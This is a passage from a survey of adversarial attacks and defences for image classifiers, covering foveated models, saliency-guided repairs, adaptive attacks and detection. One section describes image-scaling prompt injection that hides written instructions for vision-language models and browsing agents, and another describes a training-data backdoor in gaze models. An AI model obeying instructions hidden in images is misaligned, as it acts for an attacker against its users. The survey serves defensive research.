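Shrinking the images removed most of the damage from an attack computed at full size, but gave no protection against one computed at the reduced size. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, because this ResNet-50 had not trained on smaller ones. At full size, the model classified about three quarters of clean images correctly.

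In the last row, the researchers perturbed the small image directly, whereas a real attacker would usually have to submit the large one. That requirement may not help the defender much. If shrinking averages blocks of pixels, moving every pixel in a block by 8 levels also moves the small pixel by 8 levels, so the attacker can deliver the same perturbation through the large image without exceeding the limit.

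### Models that imitate the eye

Several later models replace the sharp edge of a crop with a gradual loss of detail, as in human vision. Reddy, Pant and colleagues tested two versions in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). One samples the image densely at a fixation point and more sparsely further away, much as the saliency sampler does around a salient region. The other takes crops of four sizes around the point and shrinks them all to 40 × 40 pixels. Each model averages its class scores over five fixation points, which are preset rather than selected by a saliency model.

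The attacks took the defence into account by using gradients passed through the sampling. For perturbations of up to 0.02, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 0 to 30 points higher than for the best ordinary model. Larger perturbations overcame both versions. The main tests used ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, which are easier to tell apart than a thousand.

The researchers then removed parts of the design to see which had helped. Uniformly discarding pixels and enlarging the result made the model less robust than the best baseline. Smoothing the image and then shrinking it helped somewhat, but less than combining the four crop sizes. Reddy and colleagues suspect that uneven sampling helps because the network learns to rely on larger features during training. If so, applying the same sampling to an existing classifier may not help.

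Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, introduced R-Blur, which blurs the image instead of resampling it. It adds random noise and makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It then blurs both copies more strongly further from the fixation point and blends them so that colour fades towards the edges. The distance from the fixation point $(x_f, y_f)$, in a visual field of width $W$, is

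$$e(x,y) = \frac{\max(|x-x_f|,\,|y-y_f|)}{W}.$$

Distance measured this way forms square rings, so the program can blur a whole ring at once. Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with other models under a strong white-box version of PGD. These are the ImageNet results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| Average over five rotated, shifted and sheared copies | 68.3% | 2.0% |
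| Uneven sampling (from Reddy and colleagues) | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% |

Averaging over moved copies, which resembles a random-crop defence, gave almost no protection. Shah and Raj fixed the random choices in advance, so the attacker could compute the exact gradient. Hiding these choices would have made the attack harder, but they note that stronger attacks have broken defences built on many random transformations. The uneven sampling did about as badly, despite its better results on ten classes.

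R-Blur did much better, although adversarial training was still well ahead. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the noise added during training mattered most, followed by the uneven blur. Blurring the whole image equally improved robustness only slightly and lowered clean accuracy, so low resolution alone explains little of R-Blur's advantage. On images damaged by ordinary causes such as fog or compression, R-Blur did better than adversarial training (39.0% against 34.2%).

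An attacker can also exploit the detail that a model adds back after processing a blurred image. *Top-down networks* (Lelekas, Tömen and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that start from a small, blurred copy of an image and bring in sharper copies at later layers. These classifiers resisted scattered random noise better than ordinary networks did, but not an attack that moves the picture. When only one of the three copies was perturbed, the sharpest was the most vulnerable on CIFAR-10. A system that chooses a crop from a thumbnail and then examines it at full resolution may be vulnerable in the same way.

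### When the thumbnail shows a different picture

Shrinking an image can remove or preserve a perturbation, but in an image-scaling attack it creates the deception. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) defines the attack as one in which the altered image looks like a harmless source image at full size but closely matches a different target image after a program shrinks it.

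The simplest case is a resizing program that copies single pixels without blurring first. To shrink a picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64, it copies one pixel from each 8 × 8 block and ignores the other 63. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels, 1.6% of the total, controls the whole thumbnail. If the program averaged each block instead, changing one pixel by 128 brightness levels would change the block's average by only 2.

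According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), an attacker who knows the scaling method and the output size doesn't need to know anything about the classifier. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports successful attacks on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the companies kept these settings hidden.

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) describes a good defence against this version of the attack. The researchers report that it prevents every variant they considered, and they tested it against adaptive attackers. Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that someone attempted it, so the 2023 paper studies detection separately.

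Newer attacks hide written instructions for vision-language models in images. *Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the image based on the target model's responses. It reports an 84.5% success rate across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to work the injected text into a detailed scene, such as foliage or woven cloth. The fine texture disguises the letters at full size. They then shrink the image with the Lanczos method, which removes much of the texture but leaves the letters' broad strokes. Lanczos blends neighbouring pixels, so the attack doesn't rely on a program that skips pixels.

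An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after shrinking. The researchers fixed 300 test images before showing them to four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average success depended strongly on the size of the shrunken image:

| Width and height after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
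| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The danger is therefore small for a model that receives 336-pixel images. It may be larger for a saliency model, because selectors often use much smaller thumbnails, such as the 64 pixels used by Yohanandan and colleagues or the 56 used in PatchDrop. Zhao and colleagues tested only vision-language models, though, and hiding a sentence differs from hiding or inventing a salient object. Their criterion is also based on what a model reports, so a person might still notice the text at full size. When they showed the images to AI agents operating a web browser, the hidden instructions changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4% of cases.

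Five general-purpose image transformations gave little protection. The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether the model's answers agree across several image sizes. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the researchers redesigned the attack once with the defence in mind, ScaleGuard cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the matched clean images. A more persistent attacker could redesign the attack many times.

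A similar check might protect a system that uses a thumbnail to choose where to crop. Suppose a scaling attack makes a dog appear in an empty patch of sky in the thumbnail. The selector chooses that patch, and the classifier receives a full-resolution crop with no dog in it. The system could detect the mismatch between the crop and the thumbnail, but only after using its pixels on the wrong region.

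### Attacking the choice of region

Most tests of foveated models don't let the attack affect which region is chosen. Reddy and colleagues used preset points. Shah and Raj used DeepGaze III, a model of human gaze, to choose five points per image, but they computed these on the unattacked images and kept them fixed. In practice, a system would have to choose from the attacked image. The scores for R-Blur therefore measure the classifier's robustness when the attack can't change the chosen points.

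Mukherjee and colleagues did let the selectors work on attacked images. They tested two systems:

- GFNet classifies a thumbnail first, then uses a small network to choose up to three full-resolution patches.
- FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a window around each one that seems to contain an object, and classifies the most promising window.

All the perturbations were computed on ordinary classifiers, so these were transfer attacks that were not designed to fool the selector. Under one strong attack computed on a ResNet-50, accuracy was 49.0% for GFNet, 34.7% for FALcon and 3.5% for the ResNet-50 itself. The comparison favours the two selective systems because the attack was computed using the ResNet-50's own weights.

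A fairer comparison uses perturbations computed on a ResNet-34 from 96-pixel images. GFNet scored 34.4% and the ResNet-50 13.2%, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as a nearly threefold improvement. But only GFNet had trained at that size. On clean 96-pixel images, GFNet scored 75.9% and the ResNet-50 52.4%, so GFNet kept 45% of its clean accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 25%. By that measure, GFNet did less than twice as well.

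Even these attacks sometimes affected the selection. FALcon found fewer useful starting points in attacked images, and in one example it also accepted a point far from the object. GFNet normally stops as soon as it is confident, but Mukherjee and colleagues turned this off so that it always examined every patch. Their experiment therefore did not test another weakness of GFNet, which is that in ordinary use, a perturbation that makes its first answer from the thumbnail confidently wrong would stop it before it selected any patch.

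A direct attack on a patch or token selector would target the selection scores, because they usually have useful gradients, while the final choice to keep or drop a patch does not. Suppose the object's patch scores 0.52, a background patch scores 0.48, and the system keeps only one. A perturbation that lowers the object's score by 0.03 and raises the background's by 0.03 makes the system keep the background instead. Even a perfectly robust classifier then fails, because it never receives the object.

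The saliency sampler should fail more gradually than a tight crop. Recasens and colleagues tested it on unperturbed images, but a white-box attacker could use the same gradients that train it. Suppose an attack on the earlier row of five cells moves the saliency peak from cell 4, where the object is, to cell 2. With padding, the sampled positions become 1.50, 2.00, 2.50, 3.26 and 4.42. The samples around the object are now 1.16 cells apart instead of 0.50, so the object shrinks from twice its normal size to slightly below normal, whereas a tight crop around cell 2 would have removed it.

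An attacker can also corrupt a selector during training. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) plants altered examples in the training data of a model that predicts the sequence of places a person will look at while searching for something. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the image, the written instruction or both. It then predicts that the person will look in the wrong place or overestimates how long they will look.

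SecureGaze, a method for detecting such tampering in gaze models, did not reliably distinguish the corrupted models from clean ones. *Follow My Eyes* suggests that this is partly because the corrupted predictions still vary from image to image, whereas many older attacks of this type force a single fixed answer. Unlike perturbing a photograph, this attack requires access to the training data. But a selector corrupted this way can pass every test on ordinary images and still choose the wrong region when an attacker wants it to.

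## Can a map computed on an attacked image guide its repair?

A map computed on an attacked image can guide its repair, but in published tests the map has added little, and the best-known repair of this kind failed completely against an attacker who knew about it. A repair alters the image to weaken the perturbation but keeps the whole picture, whereas a crop discards everything outside the chosen region. A saliency map can set how strongly the repair alters each part. The defender has no clean image, so the map must be computed on the attacked one. Even a correct map helps only if the repair concentrates on the right parts of the picture.

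### Replacing a few pixels

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) proposed a repair that needs no retraining of the classifier. Pixel deflection replaces a randomly chosen pixel with another chosen at random from a small square around it, and repeats this up to 100 times, changing at most about 0.1% of the image. A clean image normally keeps its label even when 1% of its pixels are replaced this way. The hope is that an adversarial perturbation is more fragile because it is computed for exact pixel values.

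The saliency map makes pixels on the object less likely to be replaced. If the map has a value $v$ between 0 and 1 at the chosen pixel, the program replaces that pixel with probability $1-v$. A pixel on the object with a value of 0.9 has a 10% chance of being replaced, and a background pixel with a value of 0.1 has a 90% chance. Prakash and colleagues chose not to blank out the background entirely, because a classifier may need the sky to recognise an airliner.

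The second step is wavelet denoising, which removes some of the noise that the attacker and the first step added. A wavelet transform represents the picture as averages and differences at several scales. Soft thresholding then moves every difference towards zero by a fixed amount $T$, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than $T$. In the simplest case, two neighbouring pixels with values of 100 and 104 have an average of 102, and each differs from it by 2. With $T = 1.5$, this difference shrinks to 0.5 and the pixels become 101.5 and 102.5. Across a strong edge, values of 20 and 200 become 21.5 and 198.5. Thresholding therefore removes most faint texture but hardly changes strong edges.

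Prakash and colleagues set a separate threshold for each band (a scale and direction) at roughly $\sigma^2/\sigma_x$, where $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the noise and $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the real detail, so bands with more real detail lose less of it. With hard thresholding, which deletes small differences and leaves large ones alone, accuracy on clean images was 39.5%, compared with 98.9% for their method.

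### Averaging the maps of five classes

The map that steers the replacements is a class activation map (CAM), and a CAM needs a class. On an attacked image the top class is usually wrong, so its map may mark the wrong thing. Prakash and colleagues average the maps of the classifier's five most probable classes, $c_1$ to $c_5$, halving the weight each time:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}}{2^i}.$$

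The robust activation map weights the top five classes by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and is then divided by its highest value so that it peaks at 1. The weights add up to 31/32, so the top class has 16/31 of the total weight and the second class 8/31.

Suppose an attack swaps the true class $t$ with the runner-up $u$ and changes nothing else. The true class's share of the weight falls from 16/31 to 8/31, or from 52% to 26%, and the runner-up's share rises by the same amount. Before the final rescaling, and with the weights scaled to add up to one, the map changes by

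$$\frac{8}{31}\,(M_u - M_t).$$

An ordinary CAM for the predicted class would change by the full $M_u - M_t$, so the averaged map changes about a quarter as much.

The earlier example of a dog beside a sofa shows what this means for the repair. On the clean image, the dog's map peaks at 3 and the sofa's at 2.9, and the attack swaps these two values. If we average only those two classes, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the higher peak becomes 3/2 = 1.5 and the lower one 2.9/4 = 0.725. Dividing both by 1.5 rescales them to 1 and 0.48:

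| | Ordinary CAM | Averaged map | Chance of replacing a pixel on the dog, averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.48, 1, 0) | 0% |
| Attacked image | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.48, 0) | 52% |

With the ordinary CAM, the chance of replacing a pixel on the dog would rise from 0% to 100%. The average roughly halves that increase, but its peak has still moved to the sofa.

The method depends on the true class staying near the top of the classifier's ranking. Prakash and colleagues found that in about 38% of cases the wrong label was the classifier's second choice for the clean image. It was often a closely related class, as with Indian and African elephants, which would have similar maps anyway. If the true class drops to fifth place, its weight in the averaged map falls to 1/31, and below fifth place it contributes nothing. A strong attack targeting an unrelated class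 could push the true class that low. Prakash and colleagues did not report results for targeted attacks because they considered these harder to compute and easier to defend against. They show several pictures in which the averaged map stays on the object better than the ordinary map, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### How much the map contributed

The main tests used ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly before any attack. Because the repair is random, the researchers also ran it ten times on each image and took a majority vote. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps.

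| Attack | Accuracy, no repair | One repair | Vote over ten repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| BIM | 14.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| FGSM, more than twice as strong | 11.1% | 61.5% | 70.4% |

The repair barely reduced accuracy on clean images and restored most of the correct labels on attacked ones. Against FGSM, replacing pixels was the more effective step, reaching 79.7% on its own compared with 40.6% for wavelet denoising alone. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, each step alone reached 95.4%.

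A separate comparison shows what the map added. It gives the share of successfully attacked images whose correct label came back:

| Repair | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels chosen uniformly | 73.5% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Pixels chosen with the map | 74.6% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 95.2% |
| Map and wavelet denoising | 76.9% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |

Using the map improved results by one to three points against three of the attacks and worsened them by a fraction of a point against DeepFool. The paper mentions samples of both 1,000 and 10,000 images, so it is hard to judge how much of these differences is due to chance. With the smaller sample, the gain against FGSM would be about seven images. Prakash and colleagues made this comparison only without the denoising, so we don't know whether the gain remains in the complete repair.

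The map should matter little here because the repair changes so few of the object's pixels. If the object covers a fifth of the picture, 100 replacements chosen without a map would hit it about 20 times, out of more than 10,000 pixels on the object. A map could prevent more damage if the repair replaced more pixels, but with 10,000 replacements, accuracy fell to 80.3% on clean images and 69.1% under FGSM.

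At the other extreme, replacing just ten pixels and then denoising gave 75.7% under FGSM. This is stronger evidence that the perturbations were very fragile than that the repair was effective, since they failed when only about one pixel in nine thousand changed.

An independent test found no benefit from the map at all. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, ran pixel deflection on CIFAR-10 with and without class activation maps:

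| Images | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, settings for FGSM | 75.96% | 75.98% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 36.35% | 36.40% |
| Clean, settings for BIM | 75.71% | 75.70% |
| Attacked with BIM | 51.66% | 51.59% |

Kou and colleagues suggest that maps may be more useful on larger images, such as those in ImageNet, which have many more background pixels. That may well be true, but their repair replaced up to 60 or 80 of only 1,024 pixels, a much larger share than on ImageNet, and reduced clean accuracy by about a quarter. A map therefore had plenty of room to limit the loss, but it did not.

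The same researchers gained more by changing how they combined the results. They ran the repair 50 times on each image and trained a small classifier on the spread of the 50 sets of class probabilities, instead of taking a vote. When the classifier was a random forest, accuracy in the FGSM test rose from 75.9% to 85.2% on clean images and from 36.4% to 38.3% on attacked images.

### When the attacker knows about the repair

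In all of these tests, the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not that anyone would repair the image. Prakash and colleagues also discussed a better-informed attacker, who could compute the gradient through both the defence and the classifier if the defence were differentiable. Random pixel replacement has no useful gradient, which they presented as an advantage.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used PGD to reduce the classifier's accuracy on repaired images to 0%. Their limit of 4 brightness levels was stricter than in the original tests. They also made the classifier give a wrong label of their choice with 97% success. Because the repair is random, they counted a success only if the classifier gave the chosen label nine times out of ten.

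Their method, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), comes from an earlier paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker runs the real repair $g$ on the image and passes the result to the classifier $f$. On the way back, the attacker replaces the gradient of $g$ with that of a similar but smooth function. The simplest choice is a function that leaves the image alone, which gives

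$$\nabla_x J\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z J\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

This approximation is very accurate for pixel deflection because the replacement step leaves at least 99.9% of the pixels unchanged. Replacing so few pixels keeps clean accuracy high, but it also makes the repair easy to attack.

Athalye and Carlini don't mention the activation map, so we can't tell from their result whether it moved. The result does show that the repair can fail without an attack designed specifically to move the map. They also reject the weaker standard that such defences had claimed to meet, which is security against an attacker unaware of the defence. They argue that this standard is not useful because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

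Kou and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only the final prediction. Given up to 5,000 rounds, the attacker needed much larger perturbations to fool the system with pixel deflection and voting than to fool the bare classifier, and the attacked images looked noticeably worse. They left the white-box test to future work, noting that the 50 to 100 repairs behind each prediction would make it very slow. The slowness may deter some attackers, but it doesn't make the prediction more robust. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against attackers with less knowledge too.

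### Compressing the background

A separate saliency model avoids the problem of choosing a class. *SAD* (Tran, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) used one to decide how strongly to compress each part of a picture. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels by the strengths of 64 wave patterns and rounds those strengths. At low quality the rounding is coarse and may remove a faint perturbation, along with some real detail. If an attack adds 3 to a strength of 0, rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 removes the change, but rounding to the nearest multiple of 2 does not.

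Their saliency model is PiCANet, a salient object detector. For each 8 × 8 block, the program averages the saliency on a scale from 0 to 255 and looks up a quality in a list $Q$ of $|Q|$ entries, numbered from 0:

$$C = Q\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\mathrm{Sal}\cdot|Q|}{255}\right\rfloor\right).$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With the list (50, 70, 90), a block that scores 200 gives $200 \times 3/255 \approx 2.35$, so it gets entry 2, a quality of 90. A block that scores 40 gives 0.47, so it gets entry 0, a quality of 50. A block that scores the full 255 gives 3, but the list has no entry 3, so a working program has to treat that case separately.

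Tran and colleagues developed this from SHIELD, which picks the quality of each block at random. They note that predictable defences are easy to circumvent and that randomness makes this harder. By that argument, replacing SHIELD's random choice with a fixed rule based on the map makes the defence easier to circumvent.

To test the repair, they perturbed images using a VGG-16 classifier, repaired them, ran other saliency models on the results, and compared the new maps with the ground truth. ECSSD contains 1,000 photographs with hand-drawn object masks. The SALICON dataset, which shares its name with the gaze model, has photographs with records of human attention. BASNet and CPD are salient object detectors. The table gives the correlation coefficient (CC), with SAD using the list (50, 70, 90).

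| Images given to the detector | BASNet, ECSSD | CPD, ECSSD | BASNet, SALICON | CPD, SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.912 | 0.904 | 0.422 | 0.464 |
| FGSM | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.409 | 0.441 |
| FGSM, uniform JPEG at 80 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 0.408 | 0.439 |
| FGSM, SHIELD | 0.830 | 0.808 | 0.409 | 0.438 |
| FGSM, SAD | 0.862 | 0.831 | 0.412 | 0.439 |
| DeepFool | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.422 | 0.464 |
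| DeepFool, SAD | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.424 | 0.464 |

SAD worked best for BASNet on ECSSD, where it recovered about a quarter of the CC that FGSM had removed. It recovered about 7% for CPD on the same photographs and made CPD's maps on SALICON slightly worse. Stronger compression didn't help. When the list of compression qualities started at 20, CPD scored 0.817 on ECSSD, lower than with no repair.

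Compressing the background might raise these scores even without an attack, because an object stands out more against a blurred background. The DeepFool rows allow a rough check, since DeepFool hardly affected the detectors. On ECSSD, SAD slightly lowered CC for the DeepFool images, so the gain under FGSM probably comes from weakening the perturbation. On SALICON, BASNet's score rose slightly under both attacks, so its small gain under FGSM is less convincing.

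The table also gives a rare measurement of how an attack on a classifier affects separate saliency models. On ECSSD, FGSM lowered CC by 0.07 to 0.08, while DeepFool lowered it by less than 0.005. Tran and colleagues don't give the strength of the FGSM attack, so the figures are hard to compare with other results.

The researchers also report earth mover's distance (EMD) and mark lower values as better, but it can't be a valid indication of quality here. EMD fell from 48.1 for BASNet's maps of the original ECSSD photographs to 45.5 after FGSM. It was lowest, at 41.2, after the researchers reduced the attacked images to a few colours, which cut CC to 0.599. Because damaging the images improved EMD, these scores don't support any conclusion about the repair.

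The larger gap is that Tran and colleagues never measure whether a classifier labels the repaired images correctly, although the attacks targeted a classifier. They leave that for future work. They also show PiCANet's map under attack for only one picture, where the map lost some upper leaves of a plant but kept most of the object. PiCANet held up fairly well in tests by Wang and colleagues, but those perturbations were computed for a different detector, and someone who knew about SAD could attack PiCANet directly. If the perturbation made the whole picture look salient, every block would get a quality of 90 and the repair would do very little.

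### Should a repair start with the background or the object?

Pixel deflection and SAD both alter the background most. The argument is that an attack like FGSM spreads its changes over the whole picture, while the evidence for the true class sits mainly on the object, so cleaning the background removes part of the perturbation but little of that evidence. Prakash and colleagues support this with maps of where several attacks place their changes on average. But an attack does not necessarily do the most harm where it changes the most pixels. In the masking experiment by Luo and colleagues, the part of the perturbation on the object did far more harm than the part on the background.

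A rough calculation shows when each strategy works. Let the margin be the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. Each region of the clean picture adds some evidence $E$ to the margin, and the perturbation there subtracts some harm $H$. If a repair removes a share $r$ of the harm and a share $d$ of the evidence, it changes the margin by

$$rH - dE.$$

Suppose the object supplies 6 units of evidence and the background 1. A strong attack does 8 units of harm on the object and 2 on the background, so the margin falls from 7 to −3. A weak attack with the same pattern does 5.8 and 1.45 units of harm, so the margin falls only to −0.25. The repair removes three quarters of the harm and a quarter of the evidence wherever we apply it.

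| | Margin before repair | After repairing the background | After repairing the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | −0.25 | 0.59 | 2.60 |
| Strong attack | −3.00 | −1.75 | 1.50 |

Repairing the background is enough to undo the weak attack but not the strong one, where even a perfect background repair would restore only 2 of the 3 units needed. Real networks don't add up regions like this, but the example fits the results for pixel deflection, which did very well against attacks that stop just past the decision boundary and less well against stronger FGSM attacks.

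A repair that alters the object too much destroys the evidence along with the perturbation. In the example, removing all the harm and all the evidence on the object would leave a margin of −1 under the strong attack.

*CIIDefence* (Gupta and Rahtu, 2019) reconstructs only small areas of the image, chosen because they most influence the current classification, and combines this with denoising. On an attacked image, these are the areas that most influence the wrong classification.

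A map that helps one kind of repair could misdirect another. Pixel deflection should spare the object, so its map has to locate the object even though the classifier has been fooled. A repair that targets the most influential regions needs a map that shows which regions led to the classifier's mistake, even if they lie off the object. Gu and Tresp found some support for the second approach when they altered the pixels that their modified map highlighted and accuracy recovered.

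### Adding the most noise where the classifier looks

The most thoroughly tested repair guided by a map is recent, and it also concentrates on the influential regions. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, used it to improve diffusion purification. In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. If $x$ is the attacked image and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy image at step $t$ is

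$$x(t) = \sqrt{\bar\alpha(t)}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha(t)}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha(t)$ falls as $t$ rises. With little noise, the perturbation survives. With a lot, the diffusion model may fill in the details of a different object. Pei and colleagues use a large $t$ where the classifier concentrates and a small one elsewhere.

Their map doesn't depend on any class. For each block of the classifier's layers, they combine the absolute activations of all channels at each position into a grid of overall activation strength. They enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the places above a threshold. The mask consists of every place marked for at least one block. An attack can move this mask only by changing the activations, whereas switching the predicted class can be enough to move a CAM.

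Pei and colleagues remove the noise in two stages. First, the diffusion model redraws only the masked area, while the program copies the rest from the attacked image and adds the right amount of noise. This continues until the noise inside the mask has fallen to the level outside it. The model then cleans the whole picture in the usual way. With these two stages alone, the redrawn area matched the surrounding texture but not the meaning of the picture, so they also repeatedly add a little noise back and remove it again in a single step.

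The tests used attacks that take the purification into account. The strongest combines PGD with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random runs. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. DiffPure is an earlier method that adds the same noise everywhere.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, noise level 0.2 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
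| DiffPure, noise level 0.3 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| DiffPure, noise level 0.4 | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| Pei and colleagues, 0.4 inside the mask and 0.2 outside | 74.5% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial training, best of three | 63.9% | 39.1% |

Under attack, the combined method was at least 11 points more accurate than any single noise level. The evidence for it is much better than that for pixel deflection or SAD, because the attacker knew about the repair. The accuracies under attack come from only 512 images, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

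The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable and depend heavily on the attack. With the same classifier design and the same limit of 8 brightness levels, accuracy with purification was 86.7% under BPDA with averaging, 80.5% under AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) and 59.4% under PGD with averaging. The lowest figure is the relevant one because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. The best adversarially trained network in the same comparison had a higher lowest figure, 63.4%, but purification kept more accuracy on clean images, at 93.2% against 88.5%.

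Stronger attacks may lower these figures further. Pei and colleagues did not use DiffHammer, which *FlowPure* (2025) describes as the leading adaptive attack on diffusion purification and says outperforms earlier ways of testing. *PurSAMERE* (2026) warns that purification can hide gradients, especially when it relies heavily on randomness, and cites evidence that such methods lose much of their accuracy under strong adaptive attacks. It therefore proposes a purifier without randomness, which attacks can test more reliably.

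It is also unclear how much of the gain on ImageNet comes from the map. The combined method adds at least as much noise everywhere as DiffPure does at 0.2, yet its clean accuracy was no lower. Either the extra noise did almost no harm, or redrawing the masked area helped in some other way. The main experiments don't include a randomly placed mask of the same size, which would separate the effect of choosing the region from the effect of redrawing it. When Pei and colleagues left out one block of layers at a time in building the mask on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, so the mask doesn't depend much on any single block.

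The main experiments also don't include an attack aimed at the mask. An ordinary attack has no useful gradient for moving the mask, because a small change in activation usually leaves a location on the same side of the threshold. An attacker could instead use the gradients of the smooth activation grids to try to push the object below the threshold, so that it receives only the weaker noise. DiffPure at a level of 0.2 gives a rough idea of the result, with 40.6% accuracy instead of 60.1%. The attacker would have to move the mask and fool the classifier with the same perturbation, which may be harder than doing either alone.

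No study from 2026 seems to have tested a purifier guided by a saliency map against an adaptive attacker. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, guide a diffusion model with edge maps at several scales instead of a saliency map to preserve the image's content, and report a processing time of about 0.2 seconds per image. Edge maps mark outlines everywhere, whether or not the classifier uses them, so the predicted class doesn't directly affect them.

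Class activations can also serve as the target of a repair. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) trains a denoising network to make the activations of a repaired image match those of the clean original. If $\Phi$ stands for these activations, $x$ for the clean image, $\tilde x$ for the attacked one and $D$ for the denoising network, the main part of the training loss is the distance

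$$\big\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(D(\tilde x))\big\|_2 .$$

The clean image is available during training, so the denoising network learns from activations that no attack has distorted. After training, it needs no saliency map, so an attacker has no map to manipulate. However, an attacker can still target the denoising network itself. In the paper where they defeated pixel deflection, Athalye and Carlini also tested the high-level representation guided denoiser, another defence that used a trained denoising network. It was differentiable and not random, so ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier reduced accuracy to 0%.

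## Can a saliency map reveal that an image has been attacked?

A saliency map often changes enough under attack to reveal the attack, but most detectors that use one have been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. A detector rejects a suspicious image or sends it for another check, which requires less information from the map than repairing the image would. If every attack moved the map's peak to the top-left corner, where clean photographs rarely have it, the map would no longer locate the object, but a detector could still catch nearly every attack by checking that corner.

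However, the defender has only the attacked image, so the change has to be recognisable without the clean original. In the earlier example of a dog beside a sofa, the attack moved the map for the predicted class from the dog to the sofa. That is a large change, but a map that highlights a sofa for the class "sofa" looks normal. A detector can work only if maps of attacked images generally differ from maps of clean images, for example by being more scattered.

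### Do gradient maps miss the change?

*Model-based Saliency for the Detection of Adversarial Examples* claims that saliency maps can reveal an attack. It argues that an attack changes which features of an image are salient, and that gradient maps don't capture the change. The paper instead uses a learned saliency model and trains two kinds of detector, one on the model's masks and the other on the salient pixels that the masks select. It tests them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ASSIRA, a collection of cat and dog photographs.

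The first detector receives only a mask of the places the saliency model selected. The second receives the pixels in those places, which contain part of the perturbation, so it could succeed by detecting the perturbation itself, even if the attack had not changed the mask.

Other researchers have detected attacks with gradient maps. Yap, Xu and Prabhu (2019), in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, observed that the gradient map of a clean photograph concentrates on the main subject and that an attack scatters it. They measured this with the Shannon entropy

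$$Q = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with the value $i$. If seven of eight pixels have the same value, the entropy is 0.54 bits. If all eight differ, it is 3 bits.

For SqueezeNet on ImageNet photographs, the average entropy was 15.27 bits on clean images, 15.46 under an attack towards a chosen class, 15.50 under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and 15.51 under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$. If colour values run from 0 to 1, these FGSM settings change each value by about 26 and 77 brightness levels, which a person could easily see.

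Yap and colleagues conclude that low entropy identifies the clean images. The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass. However, they report averages without the spread around them, so we can't work out a detection rate. If entropy follows a bell curve with the same spread for clean and attacked images, a random image attacked with the weaker FGSM would have higher entropy than a random clean one more than 99.9% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, but only 63% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits.

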